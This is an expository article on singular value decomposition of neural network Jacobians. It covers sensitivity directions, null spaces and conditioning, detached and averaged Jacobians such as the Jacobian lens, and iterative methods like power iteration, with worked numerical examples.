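# Singular value decomposition of a neural network's Jacobian: sensitive directions, ill-conditioned subspaces and how to remove them

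## What the Jacobian and its singular values measure

The Jacobian of a neural network is a table of rates of change. Each entry gives how fast one of the network's outputs rises or falls as one of its inputs changes. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard factorisation from linear algebra, turns this table into a ranked list of directions, from the small input change that moves the output most to changes that have hardly any effect. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, take the top of the list as what a network responds to and the bottom as what it ignores. *Ensemble methods for neural network-based weather forecasts* (2020) uses the same calculation to find the small disturbance of a starting state that alters a network's forecast most. Very small singular values, at the bottom of the list, make some calculations unstable, and a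 poor choice of units can put meaningless directions at the top.

### The Jacobian and the first-order rule

Take a function f with n input numbers and m output numbers. Its Jacobian J at a point x is the matrix with m rows and n columns whose entry in row i and column j is the partial derivative of output i with respect to input j, that is, the rate at which output i changes when input j alone moves. If d is a small nudge, a vector of changes to the inputs, then

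f(x + d) − f(x) ≈ J d.

Rothauge, Hu and colleagues (2019) start from this rule in *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* and note that J is also called the "sensitivity matrix". The terms the rule leaves out shrink with the square of the nudge's length, so halving the nudge cuts the error to about a quarter.

The function f(a, b) = (a² + b, a + b²) is simple enough to work through by hand. Its first output changes at rate 2a with respect to a and at rate 1 with respect to b. Its second output changes at rates 1 and 2b, respectively. At (1, 1), the Jacobian therefore has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2).

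### Singular value decomposition as a search

Among nudges of length one, the first right singular vector, v₁, is the direction that makes J v longest, and the first singular value, s₁, is that greatest length. The second right singular vector is the direction that makes J v longest among those at right angles to v₁, the third does the same among those at right angles to both, and so on until no directions remain. The lecture notes *Singular Value Decomposition (SVD)* prove that, for every k, the first k right singular vectors span the k-dimensional subspace on which the matrix acts most strongly, as measured by the sum of squared output lengths, even though each vector is chosen without regard to later ones.

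Each J vᵢ also points somewhere in output space. Dividing it by its length sᵢ gives the left singular vector uᵢ, and the left singular vectors turn out to be at right angles to one another as well. With the uᵢ as columns of a matrix U, the vᵢ as columns of V, and the singular values down the diagonal of S, the whole Jacobian factors as

J = U S Vᵀ.

The formula's factors act from right to left. Vᵀ expresses a nudge in terms of the right singular directions, S multiplies each component by its singular value, and U places the scaled components along the left singular directions.

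For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the first right singular vector is (1, 1) divided by √2. The matrix sends it to (3, 3) divided by √2, which is three times as long, so s₁ = 3. The only direction perpendicular to it is (1, −1) divided by √2, which the matrix leaves unchanged, so s₂ = 1. A nudge of length 0.1 should therefore change the output by 0.3 along the first direction and by 0.1 along the second. Applying these nudges to f itself changes the output by 0.307 and 0.100.

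Most nudges combine several right singular vectors. Rothauge and colleagues write such a nudge as a sum of components αᵢ along these vectors, so the output change has length equal to the square root of the sum of αᵢ²sᵢ². A nudge of length 0.1 to the input a alone has two equal components of about 0.071, and the formula gives an output change of 0.22, between the two extremes. J maps the circle of unit nudges to an ellipse, or a sphere to an ellipsoid in higher dimensions. Higham (2015) points out in *The Singular Value Decomposition* that the singular values are the lengths of the semiaxes.

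When two singular values are equal, their singular vectors are not unique. At the point (0, 0), the Jacobian of f has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it swaps the two inputs without stretching any direction. Both singular values are 1 and all directions are equally influential. Any pair of perpendicular unit vectors can therefore serve as v₁ and v₂, although an SVD routine returns only one pair.

### Rank, null space and condition number

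The rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values. Its null space is the set of input directions that it maps exactly to zero. At the point (0.5, 0.5), the Jacobian of f has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), with singular values 2 and 0, so its rank drops to 1. The null space is the line along (1, −1), so raising a and lowering b by the same amount leaves both outputs unchanged to first order.

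Measured or computed matrices rarely have singular values of exactly zero. Rounding alone can turn a low-rank matrix into a full-rank one, so the lecture notes recommend counting only the singular values that are not extremely close to zero. The near-null space is a looser version of the null space, defined as the span of the right singular vectors whose singular values lie below a stated threshold. For example, moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.51, 0.51) changes the singular values of f's Jacobian to 2.02 and 0.02. The null space then contains only the zero vector, but with a threshold of 0.1 the direction (1, −1) is still near-null.

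The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. Moler (2017), in *What is the Condition Number of a Matrix?*, describes it as the ratio of the greatest stretching to the least. For f it is 3 at (1, 1), 101 at (0.51, 0.51) and infinite at (0.5, 0.5). A matrix with a large condition number is ill-conditioned. Moler adds that people who use the word are usually thinking of the inverse, which goes from an output change back to the nudge that caused it. Because the condition number is a ratio, multiplying every entry of the matrix by the same non-zero number does not change it (MathWorld, *Condition Number*).

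A trained network's singular values can be very uneven. *Neural Expansion* (2026) examines a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures, each represented by 3,072 numbers. Typically, only 10 to 15 singular values of the network's Jacobian are clearly above zero, and more than 99.5% are effectively zero. For any one picture, small pixel changes in nearly all directions therefore barely alter the network's internal representation. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) compares the singular values of four image encoders, networks that turn pictures into vectors. The values fall off quickly in CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE but stay nearly level in Barlow Twins.

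The spectrum also depends on which part of a network one decomposes. Rothauge and colleagues studied residual networks, image classifiers built from units that each add a correction to their own input. The Jacobian of a single unit usually has high rank, and a large share of its singular values form a plateau at 1, because the unit passes its input through and changes it only in part. When they multiplied the passed-through input by a constant, the plateau moved to that constant. The Jacobians of whole stages, each a chain of 9 or 18 units, have no plateau and a few very large singular values.

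### Why singular values and not eigenvalues

Eigenvalues cannot replace singular values here because most Jacobians do not have them. An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple, so the inputs and outputs must be in the same space. If a network takes 3,072 numbers and returns 10, its Jacobian has no eigenvalues.

Even for a square matrix, the eigenvalues and singular values can differ greatly. *Eigenvalues and Singular Values*, an online text, gives a family of examples that includes the matrix with rows (0, 100) and (0.01, 0). Its eigenvalues are 1 and −1, but its singular values are 100 and 0.01. Applying the matrix once stretches a nudge of the second input by a factor of 100 and shrinks a nudge of the first input by the same factor, while applying it twice returns every vector to where it began. Singular values measure sensitivity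 because sensitivity concerns a single pass from input to output, whereas eigenvalues describe repeated application. The two sets of values coincide for the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) because it is symmetric and has positive eigenvalues.

The squared length of J v equals vᵀ(JᵀJ)v, so the right singular vectors of J are the eigenvectors of JᵀJ, and the singular values are the square roots of its eigenvalues. Higham (2020), in *What Is the Singular Value Decomposition?*, gives the derivation. This is useful because JᵀJ is easy to average over many inputs. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) averages it over 8,000 particle-detector events. The eigenvalues of the average rank its eigenvectors by their typical effect across events instead of their effect at one event.

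### Where the Jacobian sits in a transformer

Much of the work on language models concerns transformers, the design behind current systems. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each, called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) puts the size of this vector at hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, using attention weights that set how much each position contributes to another. The multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, then processes each position separately. Before each part reads the stream, a normalisation step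 rescales the vector to a standard size. After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it coming next.

Words are discrete, so derivatives in a language model are taken with respect to vectors, either the embeddings or the residual stream at some later layer. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) uses the Jacobian from the residual stream at one layer and position to the final residual stream at the same position or a later one. In an SVD of this Jacobian, the right singular vectors are directions in the earlier stream and the left ones are directions in the final stream. Multiplying the effect on the final stream by the unembedding matrix shows which words' logits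 rise or fall.

Directions describe the residual stream better than single coordinates do. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so no single coordinate is special. Such a rotation doesn't change the singular values, and the singular vectors rotate with the stream.

### The Jacobian against the weights

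Researchers also apply SVD to a network's weight matrices, the tables of numbers that training sets and that then stay fixed. For a purely linear map f(x) = W x the two analyses are the same, since the Jacobian is W at every point. They part company as soon as the network has a nonlinearity. A two-layer network W₂ g(W₁ x), where g acts on each number separately, has the Jacobian

J = W₂ D W₁,

in which D is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes of g at the current values of W₁ x. For the common choice of g that sets negative numbers to zero and passes positive ones through, every slope is 0 or 1. The input therefore switches rows of W₁ on and off. Attention weights and normalisation factors in a transformer depend on the input in a similar way.

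The SVD of a weight matrix does not depend on the input, so one computation covers every prompt. It ranks directions by how strongly that matrix acts on them, whether or not later layers use the result. The SVD of a Jacobian accounts for everything between two chosen points in the network, including later layers that cancel an earlier layer's effect. However, it holds for only one input, and the Jacobian must be recomputed for each new one. According to *Ensemble methods for neural network-based weather forecasts*, this takes one gradient computation for every number in the output.

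Rothauge and colleagues compared how the singular values change with the input. They overlaid the spectra that five test pictures produced in the same residual units and found almost no difference. This doesn't show that the singular directions were also similar, because matrices with the same singular values can have different directions. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) and the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 3) both have singular values 3 and 1, but the input coordinate that affects the output most in the first matrix affects it least in the second.

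### Two limits

A Jacobian describes how a network responds to small nudges near one point. The example function has singular values of 3 and 1 at (1, 1), 2 and 0 at (0.5, 0.5), and 1 and 1 at the origin, so a ranking of directions at one point may not hold at another. For larger nudges, the higher-order terms that the Jacobian omits matter more. At (0.5, 0.5) the direction (1, −1) has a singular value of zero, and a nudge of length 0.1 along it changes the output by 0.007, but a nudge of length 1 changes it by 0.7. A zero singular value therefore shows only that the output has zero slope in that direction at that point, and a researcher who wants to claim that the network ignores the direction more generally has to test larger steps.

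Which directions count as sensitive also depends on how we measure the length of the nudge and of the output change. The weather paper defines its most effective disturbance "with respect to some norm" and then uses Euclidean length, partly because standard SVD routines assume it. The neutrino paper first standardises its activations, so that a nudge of length one is the same number of standard deviations along every coordinate. Rotating the coordinates leaves the singular values unchanged, but stretching one coordinate changes them and can reorder the directions, even though the network still computes the same function.

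## Which Jacobian is decomposed: ordinary, detached, frozen and averaged

A transformer has more than one Jacobian, depending on where researchers perturb the network, where they measure the effect and which intermediate quantities they allow to change. In the ordinary Jacobian, all intermediate quantities can change. Researchers compute modified Jacobians by, for example, holding some operations constant or averaging over prompts. These modifications alter what a singular value measures, and a direction in the null space of one Jacobian can be a top singular direction of another.

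### The ordinary Jacobian

A language model takes in a sequence of embedding vectors, so its Jacobian consists of blocks, one for each token. Each block gives the first-order effect of a small change in that token's embedding on the final vector. In Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, each embedding has 3,072 numbers, so each block is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix, according to Golden (2025) in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses linearised relations of this kind to find which earlier tokens most strongly influence a given prediction.

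Between layers, the ordinary Jacobian has a particular form. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, a single layer's Jacobian is I + Jₗ, where the identity matrix I represents the copy that passes through unchanged and Jₗ represents what the layer adds. The chain rule multiplies these factors. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) expands the product as

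J = I + (the sum of all Jₗ) + (products of two or more Jₗ).

In the expansion, a single Jₗ carries a small change from one token to another in one attention step, and a product of two carries it through a token in between. The I term passes on every change, so v can be a null direction only if the layers together add −v at its own position, which removes it from the final stream there.

### From image denoisers to the detached Jacobian

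The ordinary Jacobian describes changes in the output, but in some networks it also reproduces the output itself. Mohan, Kadkhodaie and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, built networks that remove noise from pictures and left out the biases, the constants that a layer normally adds to its result. Each unit in such a network passes positive numbers through and sets negative ones to zero. Doubling every pixel value switches no unit on or off, so it simply doubles the output. In general f(tx) = t f(x) for any positive t, and differentiating both sides with respect to t at t = 1 gives

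f(x) = J(x) x.

Each output pixel is thus a weighted sum of the noisy input pixels, and the weights form a row of J. These weights vary with the picture's content. Mohan and colleagues analysed the SVD of J for ten natural pictures with added noise. Leaving out the biases also improved denoising at noise levels outside the training range, where networks with biases performed poorly.

Many transformers also have no biases, yet the formula fails for them. In the later paper *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Transactions on Machine Learning Research, 2025), Golden applied the ordinary Jacobian to the embeddings of a short prompt and got a vector far from the model's output. Golden's fix changes how the software computes derivatives but not the model's output. The fix works because every operation in these models has the form A(x)·x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input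 x. Golden computes A at the actual input x* and uses the "detach" command to make the software treat it as a constant, so the derivative acts only on the remaining factor x. The result is the detached Jacobian. Three kinds of operation need this treatment.

RMSNorm, the normalisation step, divides a vector by a measure of its own size:

norm(x) = x / √var(x).

The detached version is x / √var(x*), in which the denominator is a fixed number.

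In the MLP, a gated activation multiplies a number by a gate that depends on the input. The simplest case is Swish, x·sigmoid(x), where the sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Golden freezes the sigmoid, treating it as a constant when differentiating, so the detached slope equals the gate's value. At x = 1 the detached slope is 0.731, while the ordinary slope is 0.928 because increasing x also increases the gate. At about x = −1.28, Swish reaches its minimum, so the ordinary slope is zero, but the detached slope is 0.218. A direction that feeds only this unit is therefore null in the ordinary Jacobian but not in the detached one. Llama 3 uses SwiGLU, which multiplies Swish(Wx) by Zx elementwise, where x is now the input vector and W and Z are weight matrices. Golden freezes the whole factor Swish(Wx).

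Attention computes its weights from queries Q and keys K, which are linear transforms of the input. A function called softmax turns their match scores into positive weights that sum to one, and these weights mix a third linear transform, the values W_V x:

Attn(x) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · W_V x.

Golden freezes the softmax at its value for x*, so the mixture is linear in x.

With all three changes in place, the model's output y* for the input vectors x₀*, …, x_k* is a sum with one matrix for each token:

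y* = J₀⁺(x*) x₀* + J₁⁺(x*) x₁* + … + J_k⁺(x*) x_k*.

The first version of the paper reports a relative error of about 10⁻⁶ in single precision and 10⁻³ in half precision. The later version reports less than 10⁻¹³ in double precision. The formula is an exact identity, so its two sides differ only by rounding error, which is smaller in double precision.

A small error therefore confirms that the software froze the intended terms, but the resulting split of the output into contributions is not unique, because other choices of frozen terms reproduce the output equally well. For example, the product g(a, b) = ab equals 6 at (2, 3). Freezing a gives the Jacobian (0, 2), whose null direction is (1, 0), while freezing b gives (3, 0), whose null direction is (0, 1). Multiplying either Jacobian by the input (2, 3) gives 6. The ordinary Jacobian is (3, 2), which gives 12 and has the null direction (2,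 −3). SwiGLU is also a product, so freezing Zx and the sigmoid instead of Swish(Wx) would give a different matrix with the same output.

### What contributed and what a nudge would change

Normalisation shows the difference between the two Jacobians most clearly. Let norm(x) = x/|x|, which differs from RMSNorm only by a constant factor, and take x = (3, 4). The length of x is 5, so the output is (0.6, 0.8).

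The ordinary Jacobian has the rows (0.128, −0.096) and (−0.096, 0.072), with singular values 0.2 and 0. The zero singular value belongs to the direction of x, so the Jacobian maps x to (0, 0). Consistent with this, lengthening x to (3.3, 4.4) leaves the output at (0.6, 0.8).

The detached Jacobian treats the length 5 as a constant. Its rows are (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2), so both singular values are 0.2 and it has no null direction. Multiplying it by x gives the correct output, (0.6, 0.8), but using it to predict the effect of lengthening x to (3.3, 4.4) gives (0.66, 0.88), which is wrong.

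The detached Jacobian describes how the input contributed to the output, while the ordinary Jacobian predicts the effect of a small change to the input. In this example, the direction of x supplies the whole output, but moving along it doesn't change the output. Finding directions to which a network is insensitive requires the ordinary Jacobian, because the detached one can have a large singular value for a direction along which small changes have no effect.

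Golden acknowledges that the detached Jacobian is accurate only at the exact input for which it was computed, and expects it to be very different a short distance away. Golden adds that this matters less for language models, because their inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens and never points in between. This applies to the input embeddings but not to the residual stream at later layers, where activations vary continuously and researchers often add vectors. Golden also adds vectors there in a pilot test on three models, computing a detached Jacobian at a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", multiplying it by the embeddings of an unrelated sentence and mixing the result into that sentence's activations. One of the models, Qwen 3 8B, then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden takes this as evidence that the matrix captures meaning, though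 the paper shows only one sentence per model. The exactness of the reconstruction cannot explain the effect, because the matrix was applied to a different input from the one for which it was computed.

The SVD of a detached Jacobian also has a different interpretation. An ordinary Jacobian acts on small input changes, which can point in any direction, so a large singular value is enough to make a direction influential. A detached Jacobian multiplies a particular vector x, and the i-th direction adds sᵢ(vᵢ·x)uᵢ to the output. A direction with a large sᵢ therefore adds little if x is nearly orthogonal to vᵢ.

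Golden's later paper measures the effective number of directions by the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square. Over 100 short phrases, the average for the first token was 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. Golden concludes that a few singular vectors are enough to approximate the whole forward computation, but a low stable rank is not enough to support this, because the approximation also depends on the components of x. For example, a matrix with singular values 10 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.01. If x has components 0.01 and 1 along its two right singular vectors, the top direction adds 0.1 to the output and the other adds 1.

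### The Jacobian lens

Golden's matrices describe a single prompt. The researchers at Anthropic who wrote *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* wanted to know what an activation tends to make a model write across many contexts. Their Jacobian lens averages ordinary Jacobians:

Jₗ = mean over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t).

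Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The average covers 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text that resembles the model's training data, and gives one square matrix per layer. *Anthropic's J-lens a research engineer's analysis* explains that each backward pass starts from one coordinate of the target vector and computes the corresponding row of the Jacobian. The pass goes through all the earlier layers, so one set of passes is enough for all of them.

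To read an activation h, the lens multiplies it by Jₗ and then applies the model's usual last steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Jₗ h)),

where W_U is the unembedding matrix. The result is a ranking of the words in the vocabulary.

Each word also has its own lens vector, Jₗᵀu, where u is the word's row of the unembedding. The supplement to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that this vector is the direction that raises the word's score most steeply on average, however much the Jacobians of single prompts differ. A nudge d in one context changes the score by uᵀJd to first order, where J is that context's Jacobian. The average of this change over contexts is (Jₗᵀu)·d, which is greatest, for a nudge of fixed length, when d points along Jₗᵀu. This holds only if u includes the fixed scale factors of the final normalisation.

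Golden compared the lens with the detached Jacobian in a comment under *A review of Anthropic's Global Workspace paper*. He distinguishes finding the variables that a model represents from finding how the model computes them. The lens helps find the variables, and Golden offers the detached Jacobian as a way to see the computation, since it captures the whole forward pass for one prompt in a set of matrices.

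The Jacobian lens is built from ordinary derivatives, which describe the effect of small changes, but its readout multiplies the matrix by the whole activation h. The (3, 4) example shows that such a product need not resemble the output. Anthropic found that, through most of the network, the Jacobian lens was further from the model's actual next-token predictions than the logit lens, which applies the unembedding directly to h. Anthropic counts this in the Jacobian lens's favour, because it is meant to find the intermediate concepts in a computation rather than predict the answer. On questions that need several steps of reasoning, removing the Jacobian-lens vector of an unstated intermediate concept disturbed the output about twice as much as removing the corresponding logit-lens vector.

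### Frozen attention and other choices

Freezing can be limited to some nonlinear operations. A frozen-attention Jacobian, for example, treats the attention weights as constant but lets normalisation and gates respond as usual. According to Anthropic, this separates "what gets moved" from "what gets attended to".

Suppose a position attends to two earlier tokens with values 1 and 0 and match scores q and 0. The first token's attention weight is sigmoid(q), which is also the output. At q = 0, the ordinary Jacobian gives a slope of 0.25 with respect to q, but the frozen-attention Jacobian gives 0. Any direction that affects only the attention weights therefore lies in its null space, even if that direction has a large effect in the real model.

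Anthropic compared this variant and several others on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. It measured how well the lens recovers known intermediate concepts and how much the output changes when researchers remove the directions the lens finds.

| Choice | Default | Alternatives | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target layer | Next to last | Last | The last layer sometimes adds noise to the readouts; the default is slightly better at recovering concepts |
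| Attention weights | Free to respond | Frozen | Freezing can increase the effect of removing directions |
| Target positions | The same and all later ones | Only the same; only later ones | Results broadly similar |
| Combining Jacobians | Mean | Median; mean without outliers | Results broadly similar, with a small advantage for the mean when the target is the next-to-last layer |
| Number of prompts | 1,000 | From 1 upwards | Better than the other lenses from 10 prompts, with modest gains after that |
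| Text and positions | Resembling training data, all positions | Narrower text; leaving out early tokens or those before punctuation | No meaningful improvement |

The default target is the next-to-last layer, although the formula refers to the final layer. Anthropic suggests that the final layer specialises in adjusting next-token predictions and holds less meaning.

Two versions of the lens could score equally well on these readout and removal tests and still have different null spaces, because neither test examines the bottom singular vectors. The results on prompt numbers may not carry over to other models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, the logit lens ranked the correct answer higher than the J-lens did at all 11 layers tested. Raising the number of sequences from 30 to 150 made almost no difference. Since 10 prompts were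 enough for Sonnet 4.5, a shortage of prompts is unlikely to fully explain the GPT-2 result, but the two studies used different tests.

### How averaging creates false null directions

Averaging Jacobians across contexts can create a null direction that none of them has, because effects of opposite sign cancel. For example, let the Jacobian have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) in context A, and (1, 0) and (0, −1) in context B. Both matrices have singular values 1 and 1, so neither has a null direction. Their mean has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), with singular values 1 and 0. The second input direction is therefore null in the mean, although it has a gain of 1 in each context.

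Sign changes of this kind are plausible in language. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, give the example of a prompt that announces "today is opposite day", after which a model has to process the same information differently. Their theory splits the length of the averaged response to a unit direction v into three factors:

|Jₗ v| = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v).

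The magnitude a(v) is the average length of the response over all contexts and all distances from the nudged token to the later token where the effect appears. The lag coherence ρ_τ, between 0 and 1, is the share that remains after averaging the responses over distance. The context coherence ρ_c is the share that then remains after averaging over contexts. In the example above, the second direction has a = 1 and ρ_c = 0. A small singular value of the lens can therefore mean that the network hardly responds to a direction, or that it responds strongly but the responses cancel when averaged.

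Averaging can also flatten the spectrum. The two earlier matrices, one with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) and the other with rows (1, 0) and (0, 3), each have singular values 3 and 1. Their mean has singular values 2 and 2, so it stretches every direction equally. Ostrow and colleagues prove more generally that matrices with the same steeply falling singular values but shuffled directions average to a matrix with a flat spectrum.

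They also looked for such differences in four open language models with between 2 and 14 billion parameters. For each model they computed 768 Jacobians from the middle layer to the last, using prompts that included news, recipes and program code. In two-dimensional maps of the top 100 singular values and of the singular vectors, the mean Jacobian was separate from the individual ones. However, these Jacobians measure how a nudge at one token affects the next token, so they leave out the passed-through copy I at the nudged position. Anthropic's average includes this copy, which is the same in every context. The full lens may therefore resemble individual Jacobians more closely than these maps suggest.

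In a trained network, the cancellation may be incomplete. Ostrow and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on artificial sequences generated by several hidden states. For some states, a key symbol determined whether the state appeared as itself or as its opposite, so the correct use of the evidence changed sign with the key. The lens ranked the states in the order the theory predicted, with the state that flipped half the time last. The context coherence of that state would be zero for an ideal predictor but was much higher in the trained transformers, which suggests that they had learned to handle the state in a way that depended less on context.

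### The mean of J or the mean of JᵀJ

Averaging JᵀJ instead of J, as the neutrino study did, avoids the cancellation because squared lengths are never negative. In the two-context example, the mean of JᵀJ is the identity matrix, so both directions have a typical effect of 1, as they do in each context.

For a nudge d, the two averages are related by

mean of |Jd|² = |mean of Jd|² + mean of |Jd − mean of Jd|².

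The last term measures how much the response varies between contexts, which the mean of JᵀJ includes and the mean of J leaves out. A direction that is null under the mean of JᵀJ is therefore null in every context that went into the average, and so also null under the mean of J. A direction that is null only under the mean of J still produces responses in some contexts, but they cancel when averaged.

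The two averages can also disagree about which direction ranks first. If the second direction in the example has effects of +3 and −3 instead of +1 and −1, the mean of J still has singular values of 1 for the first direction and 0 for the second, but the mean of JᵀJ has eigenvalues of 1 and 9, which reverses the order.

In *JLD*, Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026) used the mean of JᵀJ to measure how different two pictures look to people. They computed the Jacobian of the image encoder DINOv2-S from the vectors after its first layer to its final output, and averaged JᵀJ over 100 unlabelled photographs. The top 64 of the 384 eigenvectors accounted for 76.5% of the total squared sensitivity. Comparing pictures along only these 64 directions raised the correlation with human judgements on a standard test set from 0.784 to 0.850. They call their matrix a "Jacobian lens", a name Anthropic also uses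 for a different object.

Saini and colleagues also prove a bound on the effect of the directions they discard. A small perturbation orthogonal to the top k eigenvectors changes the output by at most √μₖ₊₁ times the perturbation's length, where μₖ₊₁ is the next eigenvalue and the output change is measured as a root mean square over the averaged contexts. The SVD of the mean of J does not guarantee this bound.

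The mean of J preserves output directions, so its left singular vectors show which words a direction promotes, whereas JᵀJ retains only the size of the effect. *An exploration of the J-lens*, a study of Google's Gemma-4-31B, points out that averaging J favours input directions that shift the output in nearly the same direction in every context. This is useful for adding a vector to a model's activations and getting a consistent result. The mean of JᵀJ is safer for identifying directions that a network ignores.

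Even then, a near-null direction can have a large effect in rare contexts. If a unit nudge along it changes the output by 10 in one context out of 10,000 and by nothing in the others, its root mean square effect is only 0.1. With a threshold of 0.2, the direction would count as near-null, and we would find the exception only by checking the largest effect in any single context.

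## The most sensitive directions: how they are found and what they do

Computing a whole Jacobian to find its few most influential directions is wasteful. *Deep causal transcoding*, a framework for finding directions that change a model's behaviour, reports that the full matrix between two layers of Qwen1.5-7B-Chat takes 4,096 backward passes, because the language model's residual stream has 4,096 numbers. In image networks, the matrix can also be hard to store. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2017) estimates the size of one such matrix at roughly 30 terabytes. Researchers therefore use iterative methods, which need only the products of the Jacobian with a few vectors. These methods find the top singular vectors quickly but make very little progress towards the bottom ones.

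### Multiplying by the Jacobian without building it

A Jacobian-vector product, J v, is the first-order change in the network's output when its input changes by v. One forward pass computes it by carrying v along with the activations and multiplying it by each layer's Jacobian in turn.

A vector-Jacobian product, Jᵀu, maps a direction u in output space back to input space. The result is the gradient of u·f(x), the output's component along u, with respect to the input. Backpropagation computes it with the same backward pass used to compute gradients during training.

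Where software offers only backward passes, two of them can replace the forward sweep. Khrulkov and Oseledets use the fact that Jᵀu is linear in u. For a fixed v, the function

g(u) = (Jᵀu)·v = u·(J v)

is linear in u as well, and its gradient with respect to u is J v. Differentiating the result of the first backward pass therefore gives the forward product.

### Power iteration

Power iteration starts from a random unit vector v and repeats one update:

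v ← JᵀJ v / |JᵀJ v|.

Each update multiplies v by J, then by Jᵀ, and divides the result by its length. When v stops changing, it is the first right singular vector. The length of J v is then s₁, and J v divided by s₁ is the first left singular vector.

To see why this works, write the starting vector as a sum of components cᵢ along the right singular vectors. Multiplying by JᵀJ scales each component by sᵢ², so after k updates the component along vᵢ, relative to the one along v₁, is

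(cᵢ/c₁) · (sᵢ/s₁)²ᵏ.

The matrix J with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has singular values 3 and 1, and JᵀJ has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Its most sensitive direction is (1, 1). Starting from (1, 0), repeated multiplication by JᵀJ gives vectors that point along (5, 4), then (41, 40), then (365, 364). The component along (1, −1) starts out equal in size to the component along (1, 1), then falls to 1/9, 1/81 and 1/729 of it.

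Progress is much slower when the top two singular values are close. If s₂ is 0.9 times s₁, each update leaves 81% of the error, and five updates leave about 35%. When v starts with equal components along v₁ and v₂, it is still about 19 degrees from v₁ after those five updates. The estimate of s₁ converges much faster and is already within about 1% of the true value, because the Jacobian stretches directions near v₁ almost as much as v₁ itself.

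This difference matters for checking convergence. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) applies ten updates to the Jacobian of models that run the same network repeatedly on their own state, and stops when the relative change in s₁ falls below 0.001. Of 1,100 estimates, 98.6% met this criterion. In the 0.9 example, ten updates would also meet it, but v would be 7 degrees off. The criterion is adequate for reporting the singular value, but anyone who wants to interpret the vector should also check how much it moved in the last update, or repeat the run from a different random start.

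### Blocks of vectors and the Rayleigh–Ritz step

Block power iteration updates several vectors at once, stored as the columns of a matrix Q. The updates alone would turn every column towards v₁, so after each update the algorithm makes the columns perpendicular again. It usually does this with the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which goes through the columns in order and subtracts from each its components along the earlier ones.

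Gram–Schmidt never changes the direction of the first column, so that column converges no faster than a single vector would. The subspace that the columns span together converges faster. Suppose each singular value is 0.9 times the one before and the block has 12 columns. The thirteenth singular value, the largest one outside the block, is then 0.28 times the first. Each update therefore multiplies the part of v₁ that lies outside the subspace by 0.28², or 0.08, and after five updates about three millionths of it remain.

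The Rayleigh–Ritz step then extracts the individual vectors from this subspace. It forms the small matrix

(J Q)ᵀ(J Q),

which for 12 columns is only 12 × 12, and computes its eigenvectors directly. Multiplying Q by these eigenvectors gives the estimated right singular vectors, and the square roots of the eigenvalues give the singular values. For example, suppose the singular values are 3 and 1 and the two columns of Q are (v₁ + v₂)/√2 and (v₁ − v₂)/√2. They span the correct plane, but neither is a singular vector. The small matrix has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), and its eigenvectors turn the columns back into v₁ and v₂.

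The last vectors in a block are still unreliable. In the example, the twelfth singular value is close to the thirteenth, so about 35% of the twelfth vector's error remains after five updates. A common remedy is to run the block with extra columns and discard them at the end.

Golden uses a related algorithm, Lanczos iteration, for the detached Jacobian. Lanczos iteration searches the space spanned by all the vectors computed so far, whereas power iteration keeps only the latest one. With it, Golden computes the top 16 singular vectors of Gemma 3 4B for inputs of up to 100 tokens, and only the top one for inputs of more than 400. Computing the full matrix is still practical for short texts, and takes on the order of 10 seconds for eight tokens in Llama 3.2 3B.

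### Why the bottom of the spectrum is hard to reach

Each multiplication by JᵀJ increases the components along directions with large singular values relative to the rest, so the components along directions with small ones disappear first. Repeated multiplication by the inverse of JᵀJ would have the opposite effect, but each step would require solving a large system of equations, and the inverse does not exist if any singular value is zero.

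Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, avoid inverting JᵀJ by subtracting its largest eigenvalue, s₁², from its diagonal. The shifted matrix JᵀJ − s₁²I has eigenvalues sᵢ² − s₁², and the one furthest from zero corresponds to the smallest singular value. Power iteration on this matrix therefore converges to the last right singular vector.

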